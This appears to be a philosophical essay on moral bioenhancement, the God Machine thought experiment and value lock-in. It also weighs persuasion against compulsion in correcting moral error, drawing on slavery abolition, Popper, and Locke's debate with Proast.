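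In *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* (2020), Young assumes that people know about the machine. If they do, each person knows that the machine may have changed her mind at some point, but not whether it has.

Persson and Savulescu do not expect anyone to build the machine. They don't count it as moral enhancement, because it prevents bad acts without improving anyone's motives, and in *Enharrisment* they accept that it undermines freedom. They ask whether anything justifies the horror most people feel at the idea, given that it would end murder.

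### Sparrow's reply

Savulescu and Persson argued that moral education leaves people free, so changing their motives by biological means could too. Sparrow replies in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* that teaching people is a different way of treating them from giving them drugs, even if both cause exactly the same change in the brain.

Moral education, he says, happens mostly through language, even with a young child. By speaking to the child, the educator treats her as a current or future member of the community of people who talk to each other. The educator must therefore be able, if the child asks, to justify what he teaches with reasons she should accept. Once he offers reasons, she may answer with counterarguments good enough to change *his* mind.

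A biomedical intervention gives her no such opportunity. One person acts on another as a technician acts on an object, and Sparrow thinks the only appropriate test of technical action is whether it works.

The council could easily run such an evaluation by counting the residents who no longer want lamb. The drug would be a complete success if no resident still wanted lamb, but the count would not show whether eating it was wrong. If the farmer still wanted lamb after a month of treatment and gave three good reasons for eating it, the council's doctors would conclude that he needed a higher dose.

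The drug also makes people's behaviour less sensitive to evidence. Suppose vets discovered that lambs on the hillside suffered far less than anyone had thought. The teacher, who gave up lamb because of that suffering, might reconsider. A resident who had taken the drug could accept the finding and still not want lamb. Sparrow makes a similar point about drugs that make people loving or brave. He says beer and whisky can do that, but only a very good drug could make people love only what deserves it.

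The council could hold a year of public meetings before giving anyone the drug. This would be much better than not asking, because the council would hear every objection that anybody had thought of by then. But it would hear few new objections afterwards, because the people most likely to think of them would have lost interest in the subject.

Sparrow himself uses the contrast to make a point about freedom. He concludes that education respects people's ability to act for themselves, while a drug subjects them to someone else's will. His point about the educator's mind is the argument from correction, and it would hold even if he were wrong about freedom.

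He takes the contrast from Habermas, who had already based a duty to give reasons on the way people use language. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), Habermas considered parents who choose their child's genes. As Huang explains his view, children can't choose their upbringing, but it is like joining a conversation that others have already started. They have to listen first to learn what it is about, and can then try to change its direction. Genes leave them much less room to change what their parents started. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, where parents can assume that the child would agree.

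Suppose two members of the town's majority have altered their daughter's genes so that meat disgusts her. At twenty, she asks them why and argues that their reasons are bad, and they eventually admit that she is right. She has corrected her parents, even though meat still disgusts her. If they had instead altered her genes so that she never questioned what they told her, she would not have asked. Habermas's argument is therefore strongest against changes that affect people's ability or willingness to object.

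### Two objections about freedom

The bioethicist John Harris has a different complaint. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he argues that the only reliable ways to make people more moral are familiar ones like education, or general improvements in their ability to think. He thinks someone who cannot do wrong deserves no credit for doing right, and he borrows a phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made human beings able to stand but "free to fall".

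Persson and Savulescu reply that a person who stays in a room because she wants to is staying freely, even if somebody has locked the door without her knowledge. Likewise, someone who never thinks of murdering anybody acts freely under the God Machine, which has never changed her thoughts. Huang, in *Moral Enhancement, Self-Governance, and Resistance*, adds that good moral education also makes some acts unthinkable. Confucius reportedly said that after seventy he could do whatever his heart desired without doing wrong. If losing the freedom to fall stopped someone being a moral agent, Confucius would not have been one after seventy.

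Harris's objection would apply even to a machine that banned exactly the right acts. He comes closer to the argument from correction when he says that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu quote this passage and reply that people could still learn from lesser wrongs such as tax evasion, and that some acts are so horrific that nothing people learn from them makes up for the harm. This is a good answer about what a murderer might learn, but it doesn't address what the people who decide which acts to ban might learn from someone who disobeyed them.

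Sparrow bases his main objection on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's view that freedom requires "non-domination". Pettit imagines a slave whose kindly master never interferes with anything he does. The slave is still not free, because the master could start giving orders whenever he chose. Sparrow says the God Machine dominates everyone, including people whose intentions it never changes, because a machine that can remove an intention to kill could remove any other intention too.

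The slave would be unfree even if his master were right about everything. People can also lose the means of correcting their mistakes while remaining free in Pettit's sense. Suppose all the town's residents freely choose to take the drug, and its effects are permanent. Nobody has dominated anybody, but if the residents are wrong about lamb, they have lost their best critics as completely as if the council had put the drug in the water.

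### Infants and schools

Sparrow's contrast seems to fail for very young children. Parents can't wait until a child can argue with them, so they praise, frown and hand out sweets long before then. Sparrow answers that the demand for good reasons remains even when the learner is unable to reply. This works if the question is whether parents respect the child, because they can treat her in ways they would be prepared to defend to her later. But it doesn't explain how parents discover their mistakes, because owing a baby an explanation teaches them nothing until she is old enough to argue with it.

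Most children do reach that age, and many soon start arguing with their parents. So upbringing delays correction by perhaps ten or fifteen years, unless the parents have damaged the child's ability to think for herself. Some upbringings do damage it, and Sparrow concedes that Habermas may overlook how much moral education is plain conditioning. He defends Habermas by saying that the distinction concerns the logic of the two methods, not how effective they are or how well people can resist them. But how long a mistake lasts depends on how well people can resist the method that instilled it.

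Sparrow also argues that a state which tried to improve its citizens biologically would have to take sides on what a good person is like. Huang points out that every school already does this, even one that teaches children to think independently, because some people reject independence as a value. If no state should take sides, as a liberal might say, then compulsory schooling is wrong too.

She would keep schools, but thinks the state should promote only "thin" values, the basic abilities needed for almost any kind of life, and leave people to work out the rest. She would accept some bioenhancement on these terms, but doubts that Persson and Savulescu's programme would qualify. Oxytocin, for example, seems to encourage generosity mainly towards one's own group, which many people would not regard as the right kind of altruism.

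Huang's objection is weaker against the argument from correction, because a state can promote particular values and still let people challenge them. Compulsory schooling coerces children, and some lessons are propaganda, but a fourteen-year-old can tell her teacher that he is wrong, and adults who hated school can vote to change it. Keeping to thin values reduces the chance of a mistake, but correcting one is easier when pupils can object.

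In her paper on self-governance, Huang asks whether people can reflect on an influence and resist it. She mentions a former Tasmanian politician who committed sexual offences against a child while taking medication for Parkinson's disease. The medication can greatly increase sexual desire, and the court suspended his sentence. Patients who don't know about this effect may take the new desires for their own, and some are too ashamed to tell their doctors, which makes the effect harder to discover. Doctors can still compare these patients with people who don't take the drug, but if a council gave a drug to the whole town, there would be no untreated residents for comparison.

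People can lose sight of their own interests without being drugged. Huang cites the economist Amartya Sen's figures on the Bengal famine of 1943. Only 2.5 per cent of the affected widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5 per cent of the widowers. Some of the women may have kept quiet, but Huang thinks many had come to expect so little that they didn't see themselves as ill. An official who relied on these answers would have given the men priority for medical care.

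Huang also mentions North Koreans who fled the country despite a lifetime of indoctrination. Their escapes show that even very bad education leaves some people able to resist, but we can't tell from them how many, since those who no longer have any doubts don't leave.

### Whether enhanced people could still object

Persson and Savulescu deny that the enhancement they want would bypass reasoning. They point out that people feel sympathy *for* something, such as a child's pain. Strengthening someone's capacity for sympathy means making her respond more strongly when she has a reason to feel it, and a drug that stopped her from thinking about the pain could not do that.

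Savulescu and colleagues give two examples. Sarah is a London lawyer who would rather go to a bar than give an hour a week to clients who can't pay. She takes a drug that makes her imagine other people's lives more vividly, sees what her help would mean to these clients, and decides to give the hour. James, a judge from a racist family, knows he still feels an aversion to African-American defendants. He dislikes this aversion, and a drug would reduce it. Savulescu and colleagues think a pill that made people more open to the lives of others would threaten freedom no more than reading Tolstoy does.

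These examples are persuasive, and neither drug would obviously make mistakes harder to correct. James's would make them easier to correct, because he would pay more attention to what some defendants told him. But James chose his drug to help him act on a judgement he had already made. If the council chose a drug for everybody else, it would have to decide whose lives residents should imagine more vividly. If it chose the lambs' lives, residents would still reason, and most would reach the majority's conclusion. A drug that made them more sympathetic to farmers might lead them to the opposite conclusion. In both cases, residents could give sincere reasons for their view, and the council could mistake their agreement for independent support.

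Whom people sympathize with also depends on what they already believe. Savulescu and colleagues recall that Heinrich Himmler described mass murder as a burden he had to bear for the sake of future Germans. Making him more willing to sacrifice himself for others would have made him worse, because he did not regard Jews as persons. They conclude that such enhancements suit people whose views are less mistaken. To follow this advice, an enforcer would first have to know how mistaken everyone's views were, including her own.

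People who have missed the treatment may find that nobody takes them seriously. Sparrow worries that if biology made some citizens more moral than others, the more moral ones would seem to have a claim to more political power. In the town, residents could dismiss the farmer's objections by saying that he objects only because he hasn't taken the drug.

### Improving how people reason

Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, suggests a way to avoid these problems. A *direct* enhancement aims to make people's beliefs, motives or actions match what the enhancer thinks is right. An *indirect* one aims to make people better at working out what is right and acting on it, without specifying the answer. The drug that removes the appetite for meat is direct, while a drug that helped people notice contradictions in their own views would be indirect.

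Schaefer bases his case against large programmes of direct enhancement on Mill. The enhancer may be wrong, and a programme that succeeds leaves fewer people who think differently, so it reduces dissent much as censorship does. He doesn't think choosing traits that everyone admires avoids this problem. Most people favour justice and altruism, but they disagree about what justice is and how much altruism morality demands, and choosing the dose of a drug means choosing among those views.

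Persson and Savulescu could reply that a society which never improves is better than a dead one. Schaefer answers with one of Mill's examples, the emperor Marcus Aurelius, who thought he had to persecute Christians to hold society together. People who believe that only uniformity can prevent a catastrophe may be wrong too, and they may also need dissenters to warn them of the next one. A threat could still be real and urgent enough to justify the loss, but a government would need very good evidence that it was.

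Schaefer suggests improving people's grasp of logic and understanding of concepts, and reducing biases such as the tendency to notice only evidence that supports what they already think. This would help the teacher as much as the farmer, and the teacher might be the one who changed her mind. Schaefer expects that enhanced people would sometimes reject the enhancer's values, and thinks this would be a good sign.

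The purpose of the drug matters, however. If the council chose among drugs for clearer thinking by how many people each one turned against lamb, Schaefer would count that as direct enhancement in disguise. The council would have to choose the drug only for its effect on reasoning and keep giving it to people even if they began to defend eating lamb, which most councils would find hard. Schaefer admits that the enhancer can't check whether people's moral views have improved, because she would have to judge them by her own. She can only check whether they contradict themselves less often or fall for fewer biases.

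An enforcer can also be wrong about what good reasoning is. Schaefer grants that some religious believers, and some logicians who accept true contradictions, would reject parts of his list. Suppose the council regarded strong feelings as a bias and gave everyone a drug that made them discount them. Residents would then give little weight to a farmer who wept when he described losing his flock, and they could not discover by thinking clearly that they had missed something. Schaefer's proposal largely escapes the objection from correction as long as the enhancer is right about reasoning, or leaves untreated some people who can point out her mistake. If she forced the treatment on people, they could still object that she had disrespected and dominated them.

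Schaefer also wants to help people overcome weakness of will, which he defines as acting against one's better judgement. He discusses Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*, in which Huck believes that he ought to hand over Jim, a runaway slave, but can't bring himself to do it, and thinks this is weakness. A drug for willpower would have helped him send his friend back into slavery. Schaefer replies that such cases are rare, and that people's considered judgements are usually better than their impulses.

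He may be right that cases like Huck's are rare, but they still matter, because people often begin to doubt a moral view when they find that they can't act on it. That doubt is most useful when everyone around them shares the mistake. This treatment would be safer if people chose it for themselves, as Schaefer recommends for drugs that act on particular desires, and if they could stop taking it.

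### Lewis's Conditioners

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis considered what would happen if one generation could choose the conscience of all later ones. He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really some people's power over others. Parents and teachers have always shaped the young, but they used to pass on a morality that they thought bound them too, as Lewis put it, like grown birds teaching young ones to fly. He feared that a future group of planners, whom he called the Conditioners, would treat people more as a poultry-keeper treats chicks, for purposes the chicks know nothing about.

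A pupil who shares a morality with her teacher can tell him that he has failed to live up to it. People the Conditioners made would have only the standards the Conditioners gave them. Later generations would have even less chance to object, because the people who chose their values would be dead.

Lewis thought that the Conditioners, having put themselves above morality, would have only their own impulses to guide them. The town's majority, by contrast, sincerely believes that eating meat is wrong. Lewis also allowed that people could develop traditional morality from within, but thought it idiotic to keep an open mind about its foundations. His worry about method does not depend on these views. The next generation would find it just as hard to answer a sincere council that dosed the reservoir as a cynical one.

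Sparrow doubts that real governments would be sincere. He asks why people who can't be trusted with existing technology would use this one well, when making citizens docile would be easier than making them good. A country would need strong institutions and well-educated citizens before it could safely give its government such a power, and he suspects that a country with both would not need to do so.

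### A God Machine with one mistaken rule

Suppose the town's majority controls a God Machine that prevents murder, torture, rape and the killing of lambs, and that the ban on killing lambs is a mistake. The farmer decides to slaughter a lamb. A moment later he finds that he would rather not, or wonders why he has come into the barn. He sees nothing to complain about, because as far as he knows he has just changed his mind.

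| Who might find the mistake | What they have to go on | What stands in their way |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer | He has not killed a lamb for years | He can't tell whether this was his own choice |
| His neighbours | Old cookery books and memories | Every farmer seems to have lost interest in meat |
| A court | Nothing | Nobody ever breaks the rule |
| A critic who thinks the rule is wrong | Her arguments | Nobody can act on them and show what happens |
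| The machine's operators | The decisions that it has changed | Somebody has to record these and read the record |
| An elected assembly | The critic's arguments and the operators' record | Its members may be unable to repeal the rule |

The machine's operators have the best chance of noticing that a rule is mistaken. A machine that reads every mind could give them better evidence of disagreement than any government has ever had, including people's reasons. If in one year it had changed three decisions to commit murder and four thousand decisions to kill a lamb, and most of the lamb decisions had been made by calm people who had thought carefully, somebody ought to question the rule against killing lambs. But Persson and Savulescu don't mention keeping such a record, and operators whose job was to prevent forbidden acts might see the four thousand changed decisions as evidence that the machine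 was working.

Harris asked how anyone could challenge or review the machine. Persson and Savulescu answer that a democratically elected assembly could review it regularly. If people often committed a borderline act that the machine allowed, for instance, the case for preventing it would grow stronger. But the assembly would have no comparable evidence for lifting a ban, because nobody would be committing the banned acts. Unless it also studied the decisions the machine had changed, its reviews would tend to lengthen the list of banned acts.

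Persson and Savulescu would also permanently forbid some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people without their consent, and permanently permit others. If members of the assembly were about to change the status of any of these acts, the machine would interfere. Persson and Savulescu defend this by saying that democracies make mistakes too, and that Germany democratically elected Hitler in 1933. Hitler's party had won the most seats, but the president appointed him. Still, they are right that voters can make terrible choices.

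The people who write the permanent lists are also fallible, and nobody could overrule them later. If the rule about lambs were permanent, the critic might persuade every member of the assembly that it was wrong, but they would all begin to have doubts on the day of the vote. A historian who noticed that twenty such motions had failed in the same way might guess the reason, but she could not get the twenty-first passed. This is value lock-in, even though the town would still have free speech and elections.

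Persson and Savulescu would say that lambs don't belong on the list and that hardly anyone disputes the rule against killing innocent people. That makes a mistake much less likely, but people still have to decide who counts as a person, so even Himmler could have accepted the rule. The majority might say that it covers lambs, while the farmer disagrees. A permanent right to eat lamb would be just as risky, because if the majority is right, no future assembly could protect the animals.

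We must weigh these risks against several hundred thousand murders a year. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes Savulescu and Persson as saying that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss of freedom. It might also outweigh losing the ability to correct our mistakes, if the list were short and nearly everyone had agreed on it for centuries. But preventing murders does not require deceiving people about their own minds or stopping an assembly from repealing a rule.

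A machine that only blocked the act, as the tills do, and notified people that it had done so would protect victims just as well. The farmer would be unable to use the knife, but he would still want to and would know why he couldn't, so he could complain at the next council meeting.

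## When force may be needed to correct a moral error

In the town, the majority forces its view on others and may never learn that it is wrong. But people who hold a mistaken view may already be using force against those best placed to correct them. By 1860 American slaveholders held almost four million people as property. Abolitionists had argued against slavery for decades, but it took a war to end it. If the slaveholders would never have listened, anyone who insisted on persuasion alone would have helped to prolong the error.

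### Elizabeth Anderson on slaveholders

Elizabeth Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, asks which methods changed people's minds about American slavery. White abolitionists mostly used the methods that moral philosophers still use. They appealed to principles such as the Golden Rule and the equality of all human beings before God, and they asked slaveholders to imagine changing places with their slaves. These arguments largely failed, because slaveholders could accept the principles but dispute how they applied. A master who thought his slaves could not look after themselves could say that he would want a master too if he were like them.

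Looking for inconsistencies did not help much either. Many white abolitionists shared the slaveholders' racism and their deference to the Bible, and someone who accepted those premises could defend slavery without contradicting himself. According to *Getting Right with Slavery*, Southern ministers even responded to the abolitionists' moral criticism with an organised effort to show that God had ordained slavery. In *How We Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (2015), the historian Alec Ryrie likewise describes Protestants defending slavery "ever more idealistically" as other Protestants attacked it more forcefully.

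Anderson's explanation is that power biased the slaveholders' judgement. As the philosopher Agnes Tam describes Anderson's view in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, people who have power over others and don't have to answer for how they use it find it extraordinarily hard to tell what is right from what they want. When the two conflict, they distort the facts or the principles, often without noticing. The experiments in which people ignored good advice after recalling having power also support this explanation, though they are much weaker evidence than the history.

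Anderson thinks that even sincere opponents of slavery could have this bias. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights at once, because denying them equality violated their rights. He thought slavery violated rights too, but he proposed to end it over several decades. He imagined that slaves freed immediately would form mobs and take revenge, and that masters who had robbed, raped and murdered slaves could meanwhile teach them to use freedom responsibly. Condorcet might have said he was seeking terms that slave owners would accept, as several Latin American governments later did, but he didn't propose a similar compromise with husbands over women's rights.

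Anderson gives more credit to the resistance of enslaved people. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she recalls the many volumes in which slaveholders claimed that their slaves were happier than Northern wage workers. Yet slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south to become slaves. Slaveholders could dismiss abolitionist pamphlets as the opinions of people who had never seen a plantation, but they had more trouble explaining why their own slaves ran away.

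She calls such resistance "contention", which covers everything people do to reject the rules others impose on them, including making demands and disrupting ordinary life. Only some contention involves coercion.

| What people did | What others could learn from it | Whether it coerced anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped to the North | Slaves were not content | No, although owners lost their labour |
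| Published testimony and signed petitions | What slavery was like, and how many people rejected it | No |
| Boycotted sugar, or segregated shops | The complaint was serious enough to cost money | Arguably, since sellers faced a loss if they did not change |
| Broke tools, or fought back against a violent master | How badly some masters behaved | Yes, at least when they fought |
| Fought in wars as soldiers | Slaveholders were wrong to call them unfit for freedom | Yes |

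In the French Caribbean and the American South, this unrest led the authorities to notice masters' abuses and grant slaves a few rights, such as Saturday afternoons off and a formal way to complain. Black abolitionists also corrected their white allies, who tended to think of slavery as cruelty and offer pity and protection. The Black abolitionists demanded full legal and political rights instead.

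Anderson concludes that the powerful won't really listen "until they no longer have the power to routinely enforce their desires". Her favourite modern example is the civil rights movement. Southern segregationists, she says, were happy to talk indefinitely as long as nothing changed, and they began to negotiate only when boycotts and demonstrations disrupted business as usual.

Her diagnosis is close to the argument from correction, since she also thinks that people who can simply enforce their wishes, as the slaveholders could, stop learning. She adds that those under their power may have to disrupt that power before they can be heard. That is a good reason to defend strikes, boycotts and escapes, but most of her examples fall well short of war.

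### Britain, and victims who cannot resist

Anderson's paper is open to the objection that it draws a general law from one country's history. Her other work partly answers this. Her lecture *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) examines what happened after slavery in Haiti and Jamaica. She has also lectured on the British movement against the slave trade, though that case may not support her argument.

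That movement began in 1787, and Parliament outlawed the trade twenty years later. Its organisers held public meetings, printed pamphlets, published testimony and collected enormous numbers of signatures. Tam points out that most participants were white Britons. Black abolitionists such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano were a small minority, and slaves in the colonies could not confront the slave traders as equals. Slaves had rebelled throughout history, so their rebellions alone cannot explain why opinion changed in those twenty years.

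Tam also doubts that most Britons were morally blind. The trade's defenders in Parliament seldom argued that slaves were unfit for freedom, preferring to talk about the national economy, and much of the public already thought slavery was evil. People went along with the trade because everyone around them did, and campaigners moved them by making it a matter of national honour. If Tam is right, most Britons were failing to act on a correct belief and had no moral error to correct, so neither argument about slavery nor resistance to it was quite what they needed.

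On either account, Britain used both persuasion and compulsion: campaigners persuaded Parliament, which then compelled the slave traders, most of whom it had not persuaded. A major uprising in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 also helped convince Parliament to abolish slavery itself in 1833. The argument from correction allows such compulsion, provided the traders can go on making their case. It counts as a loss whatever others might have learned from seeing the banned practice continue, but in the case of the slave trade that loss was tiny.

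A second objection is that Anderson's account offers little to those who can't resist. If an injustice is corrected only after its victims take part in mass resistance, then injustices to animals, small children and people not yet born will never be corrected. But many countries have laws against cruelty to animals and against child labour, because other people noticed the harm, argued about it and changed the law. So resistance by the victims is not always necessary, though reform may well be slower and less complete without it.

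Animal Charity Evaluators finds the British example encouraging for this reason. British campaigners also asked people to act for victims they would never meet. Many Britons profited from slavery, but few thought that ending it would ruin their society, whereas many people in the American South did. The town is more like Britain in this respect, because most of its residents, though not the farmer, could give up lamb without much trouble.

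### Popper's exception for defence

Anderson's claim is about powerful people in general, while Popper made a narrower exception to his faith in argument, for people who answer it with violence. He observed that "you cannot, by means of argument, make people listen to argument". If a man would rather shoot his opponents than be convinced by them, they have to restrain him with the threat of force before they can discuss anything. Popper set the same limit to tolerance, because people who tolerate the intolerant unconditionally will destroy themselves and tolerance.

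This exception depends on how people behave in a dispute, not on whether they are wrong. Popper thought that someone who listens without shooting is "at least infected by rationalism" and might be won over. The farmer comes to meetings and answers questions, so the majority cannot use the exception against him just because it finds his answers bad.

Many slaveholders tried to suppress arguments against slavery. As the *History of the United States* records, the *Richmond Examiner* advised Northern schoolmasters in 1854 to seek a land "where their lives will be more secure". The next year, *De Bow's Review* published a complaint that Southern schools were using abolitionist textbooks. Southern states punished people for circulating abolitionist writings, and from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. Most importantly, masters could whip enslaved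 people, who knew the most about slavery, for speaking against it.

This supports the use of force against slaveholders, but it also weakens Anderson's evidence that argument fails. The abolitionists' arguments did badly in the South partly because slaveholders had stopped almost everyone there from making them. In the North, where people could argue more freely, opposition to the spread of slavery grew until it helped elect Abraham Lincoln, and the slave states began to secede within weeks.

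Popper insisted on distinguishing attack from defence, and he wanted national and international institutions that could do so. This is difficult because nearly everybody who uses force claims to be defending something. Slaveholders said they were defending their property and the Constitution. An institution that judges between two sides may also share the error of one of them. In the *Dred Scott* case of 1857, the Supreme Court agreed with slaveholders that Congress could not keep slavery out of the western territories.

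In the town, the distinction depends on the question in dispute, which is whether lambs have a right to life. If they do, the farmer is the attacker and the majority is defending his victims. If they don't, the majority is attacking a man who has done nothing wrong. The farmer's willingness to talk does not settle this, because he argues with his neighbours and not with his lambs, just as a slaveholder could be courteous to a visitor from Boston while using force on the people he enslaved.

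### Whether force against coercion opens correction or closes it

One way to judge such force is by whether it lets people speak who could not speak before. By this test, the American Civil War did well at first. Enslaved people did much to free themselves. The historian David Roediger, whom Diepenbrock (2014) interviewed for *Professor links slavery emancipation to other social movements*, says that slaves who fled to the Union army led Lincoln to issue the Emancipation Proclamation. Congress passed the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, on 31 January 1865. History News Network's *Was Abolitionism a Failure?* calls abolitionism before the war "a flop" and notes that the amendment passed Congress because the pro-slavery South was absent.

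The war did not convert most slaveholders, but freed people could now testify in court, publish newspapers, and, after 1867, vote and sit in Southern legislatures. They could publicly contradict, from their own experience, anyone who still claimed that slaves had been content.

Even well-meaning people could misjudge emancipation if freed people were not allowed to explain their own conduct. White abolitionists had expected emancipation to test whether slaves were fit for freedom. When food production fell in former slave societies and freed people refused to work long hours, many whites took this as proof of laziness. In fact, the freed people were growing a wider range of crops to feed themselves, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. According to Anderson, they disputed their terms of work, and so won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given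 them and partly corrected racist ideas about them.

White Southerners then closed many of these routes. They used violence and fraud to keep Black voters from the polls, and after the federal government stopped protecting those voters in 1877, Southern states gradually took the vote away from most of them. A century after the war began, the civil rights movement was still arguing with people who thought segregation was right. So force had kept these routes open only while it was used to protect the people who could correct the error.

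People who end coercion by force can also go on to coerce others. The revolution that began in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 led to the independence of Haiti in 1804, and The Open University gives it as a case of slaves acting as genuinely radical reformers. But Toussaint Louverture, the revolution's most famous leader, used soldiers to keep former slaves working on the plantations because he thought the country needed the exports. Although these workers were no longer anyone's property, they had a new reason to hide what they thought.

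A ban on lamb would do less to correct moral error than emancipation did. The Union's use of force freed enslaved people to join the argument as witnesses. A ban would bring in no one new, because lambs can't argue, and it would leave the farmer with less influence than before. The ban might still be right, since saving the lambs might be worth more than whatever the town would have learned by letting him carry on.

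### Locke and Proast on making people think

The Union used force to stop people from coercing others. A clergyman named Jonas Proast defended a milder kind of force, intended to make people weigh arguments they would otherwise ignore. He was replying to John Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration*, which appeared in 1689 and argued that governments should not punish people for their religion. In *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider’d and Answer’d* (1690), Proast reduces Locke's case to five steps:

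1. There is only one true religion.
2. Nobody can be saved by it without believing that it is true.
3. Reasons and arguments produce this belief, and force cannot.
4. Force is therefore useless for bringing people to the true religion.
5. So nobody has a right to use force for that purpose.

Proast accepts the first three steps and denies the fourth. He says force can't replace arguments, but it can get people to consider them, and so "indirectly and at a distance" help them to find the truth. Nicholas Jolley's *Why Shouldn't We Compel Them to Come In?* (2017) illustrates this with penalties for missing church. A man who goes only to avoid the fine may hear a sermon that convinces him.

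Proast thought people needed the push because they choose religions badly. He said they follow their upbringing, people they admire or their worldly interests, and then grow fond of a religion because it is theirs, as parents do of their children. If someone challenges them, they study their own side's defences and become surer than before. Much of this resembles what happened to the debaters who came to believe whatever case they had to prepare. When people won't listen to persuasion, Proast says, the only human method left is to lay "Thorns and Briars" in their way.

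He rejected severe penalties, such as burning people or seizing their estates, because they make the victims hate the religion in whose name they are punished, and make spectators suspect that people who suffer so much must have a good cause. He wanted only as much force as would ordinarily get people of common sense to examine the matter carefully, though he declined to say how much that was.

Proast's central claim is plausible, because people often think hard about a question only when ignoring it becomes inconvenient. Anderson recommends disruption for the same reason, but she and Proast disagree about who should apply the pressure. The people who boycotted segregated shops could make shopkeepers lose money for ignoring them, but they could not decide when the shopkeepers had thought enough. Proast wanted the ruler to apply the pressure, and a ruler could keep fining people until they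 agreed with him.

Locke replied at length and was working on another letter when he died in 1704. One of his answers was that force of this kind helps people to the truth only "by accident", a phrase that Proast quotes in *A Third Letter concerning Toleration* (1691). An illness or a bad harvest might also set someone thinking about religion, but nobody would recommend either for that purpose. This reply is incomplete, because a government can choose whom to fine. But Proast chose the wrong people. He would have exempted members of the true church, even though by his own account they had usually taken up their religion without thinking either.

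Locke had a better reply. Eric Mack explains in *Locke on Toleration* that a recurring theme of Locke's letters is that "every church is orthodox to itself". Every ruler believes that his own religion is the true one. So if people tell rulers to enforce religion only when it is true, every ruler will think he has permission, including those who are wrong. Locke concluded that rulers should not enforce any religion, even a true one. He also doubted that rulers were especially good at finding the truth, and thought they would be worse at it in a country where they had suppressed debate.

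Proast himself had supplied some of the evidence for this. He wrote that people have "an overweening conceit of their own Judgements" and value what they have chosen because they chose it. Kings and bishops have the same conceit, but nobody was going to penalize them to make them reconsider their beliefs.

Proast's proposal would look better if it applied to everyone. The council could require every resident, including its own leader, to attend one meeting a year at which both the teacher and the farmer spoke, and fine those who stayed away. This would be coercion, and some residents would attend without paying attention. But the majority would have to hear the farmer, which a fine for buying lamb does not require.

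Locke's reply is also a problem for his own limits on toleration. He would not tolerate atheists, because he thought they could not be trusted to keep promises, or Catholics, because he thought they owed loyalty to a foreign prince. He regarded these exceptions as defending the public, not enforcing a religion. But every ruler also believes he is right about what threatens the public. Popper's rule against confusing attack with defence has the same weakness.

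#### Waldron's assessment

Jeremy Waldron (1988), in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, judges Locke's argument "inadequate and unconvincing", though still instructive. He concentrates on the claim that force can't produce belief, and criticizes it much as Proast did. A state can't threaten people into believing something, but it can influence which books they read and which sermons they hear, and these affect what they believe. Waldron also complains that Locke tells persecutors they are being irrational, when the main wrong of persecution is what it does to its victims.

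Several scholars think Waldron has misread Locke. Tate (2010), in *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, calls the claim that Locke sided with the persecutors' interests "egregiously in error". *Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* argues that Locke thought persecution usually fails because of how its victims react to it, and that he did not need a sharp distinction between the will and the understanding. *Orthodoxy, Orthopraxy, and Locke's Arguments for Toleration* (2022) finds three arguments in the *Letter*: that enforcing true religion is impossible, that it is impermissible and that it is inadvisable. If so, Waldron may have refuted the first without addressing the other two.

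Waldron's complaint applies to the argument from correction, whether or not it applies to Locke, because the reason the argument gives enforcers to hold back is what they might learn, not the wrong they do to people like the farmer. It therefore needs to be combined with the argument from respect. But an enforcer who thinks her victims deserve what they get may still care about whether she is mistaken, so an argument addressed to her can be useful. Proast's objection does less damage here, because he showed how force might help the person being forced to discover a mistake, while the argument from correction concerns the mistakes of the person using force.

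### When compulsion would be worth the risk

Whether to compel people depends partly on how likely the enforcer is to be right and how long a mistake would last. A simple calculation shows how these fit together. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Let:

- *p* be the chance that the enforcer is right
- *g* be the yearly gain from compulsion if she is right
- *d* be the number of years persuasion would take to achieve the same result
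- *l* be the yearly loss from compulsion if she is wrong
- *T* be the number of years her error would last under compulsion

If she is right, compulsion brings the benefit *d* years sooner than persuasion would, so it gains *g* × *d*. If she is wrong, everyone suffers the loss until somebody corrects the mistake, which costs *l* × *T*. Weighting each result by its probability, compelling beats persuading when

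*p* × *g* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *l* × *T*

Suppose she is 90 per cent sure, persuasion would take ten years, and *g* and *l* are both 1. The left side is 0.9 × 1 × 10 = 9. If an error would last 13 years, about as long as Prohibition did, the right side is 0.1 × 1 × 13 = 1.3, and compulsion is the better choice by a wide margin. If an error would last 100 years, the right side is 10, and compulsion is the worse choice. The two sides are equal at 90 years.

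The table keeps *l* at 1 and changes the other numbers.

| Case | *p* | *g* | *d* | *T* | Expected gain | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error that people correct quickly | 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 13 | 9 | 1.3 | Compel |
| Error that lasts a century | 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 9 | 10 | Persuade |
| Great wrong, such as slavery | 0.9 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 2,700 | 10 | Compel |
| Great wrong, enforcer unsure | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 1,500 | 50 | Compel |

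In the two cases with a great wrong, the gain is so large that it hardly matters how long an error would last. Even someone who thought she had only an even chance of being right about slavery should have been willing to compel slaveholders. Slave ships carried an estimated ten to twelve million Africans across the Atlantic, according to Teaching American History's *Slavery and Its Consequences*, and between 5 and 20 per cent of the slaves and crew died. The thirty years are also realistic, since James Walvin (2007) says in *The Emancipation Movement in Britain* that it took "the best part of 30 years" to get the House of Commons to vote against the trade.

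The historian Christopher Brown said on the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the antislavery movement arose from such unusual circumstances that it might easily never have taken off. If he is right, *d* could have been centuries, and people who waited for persuasion would have waited in vain.

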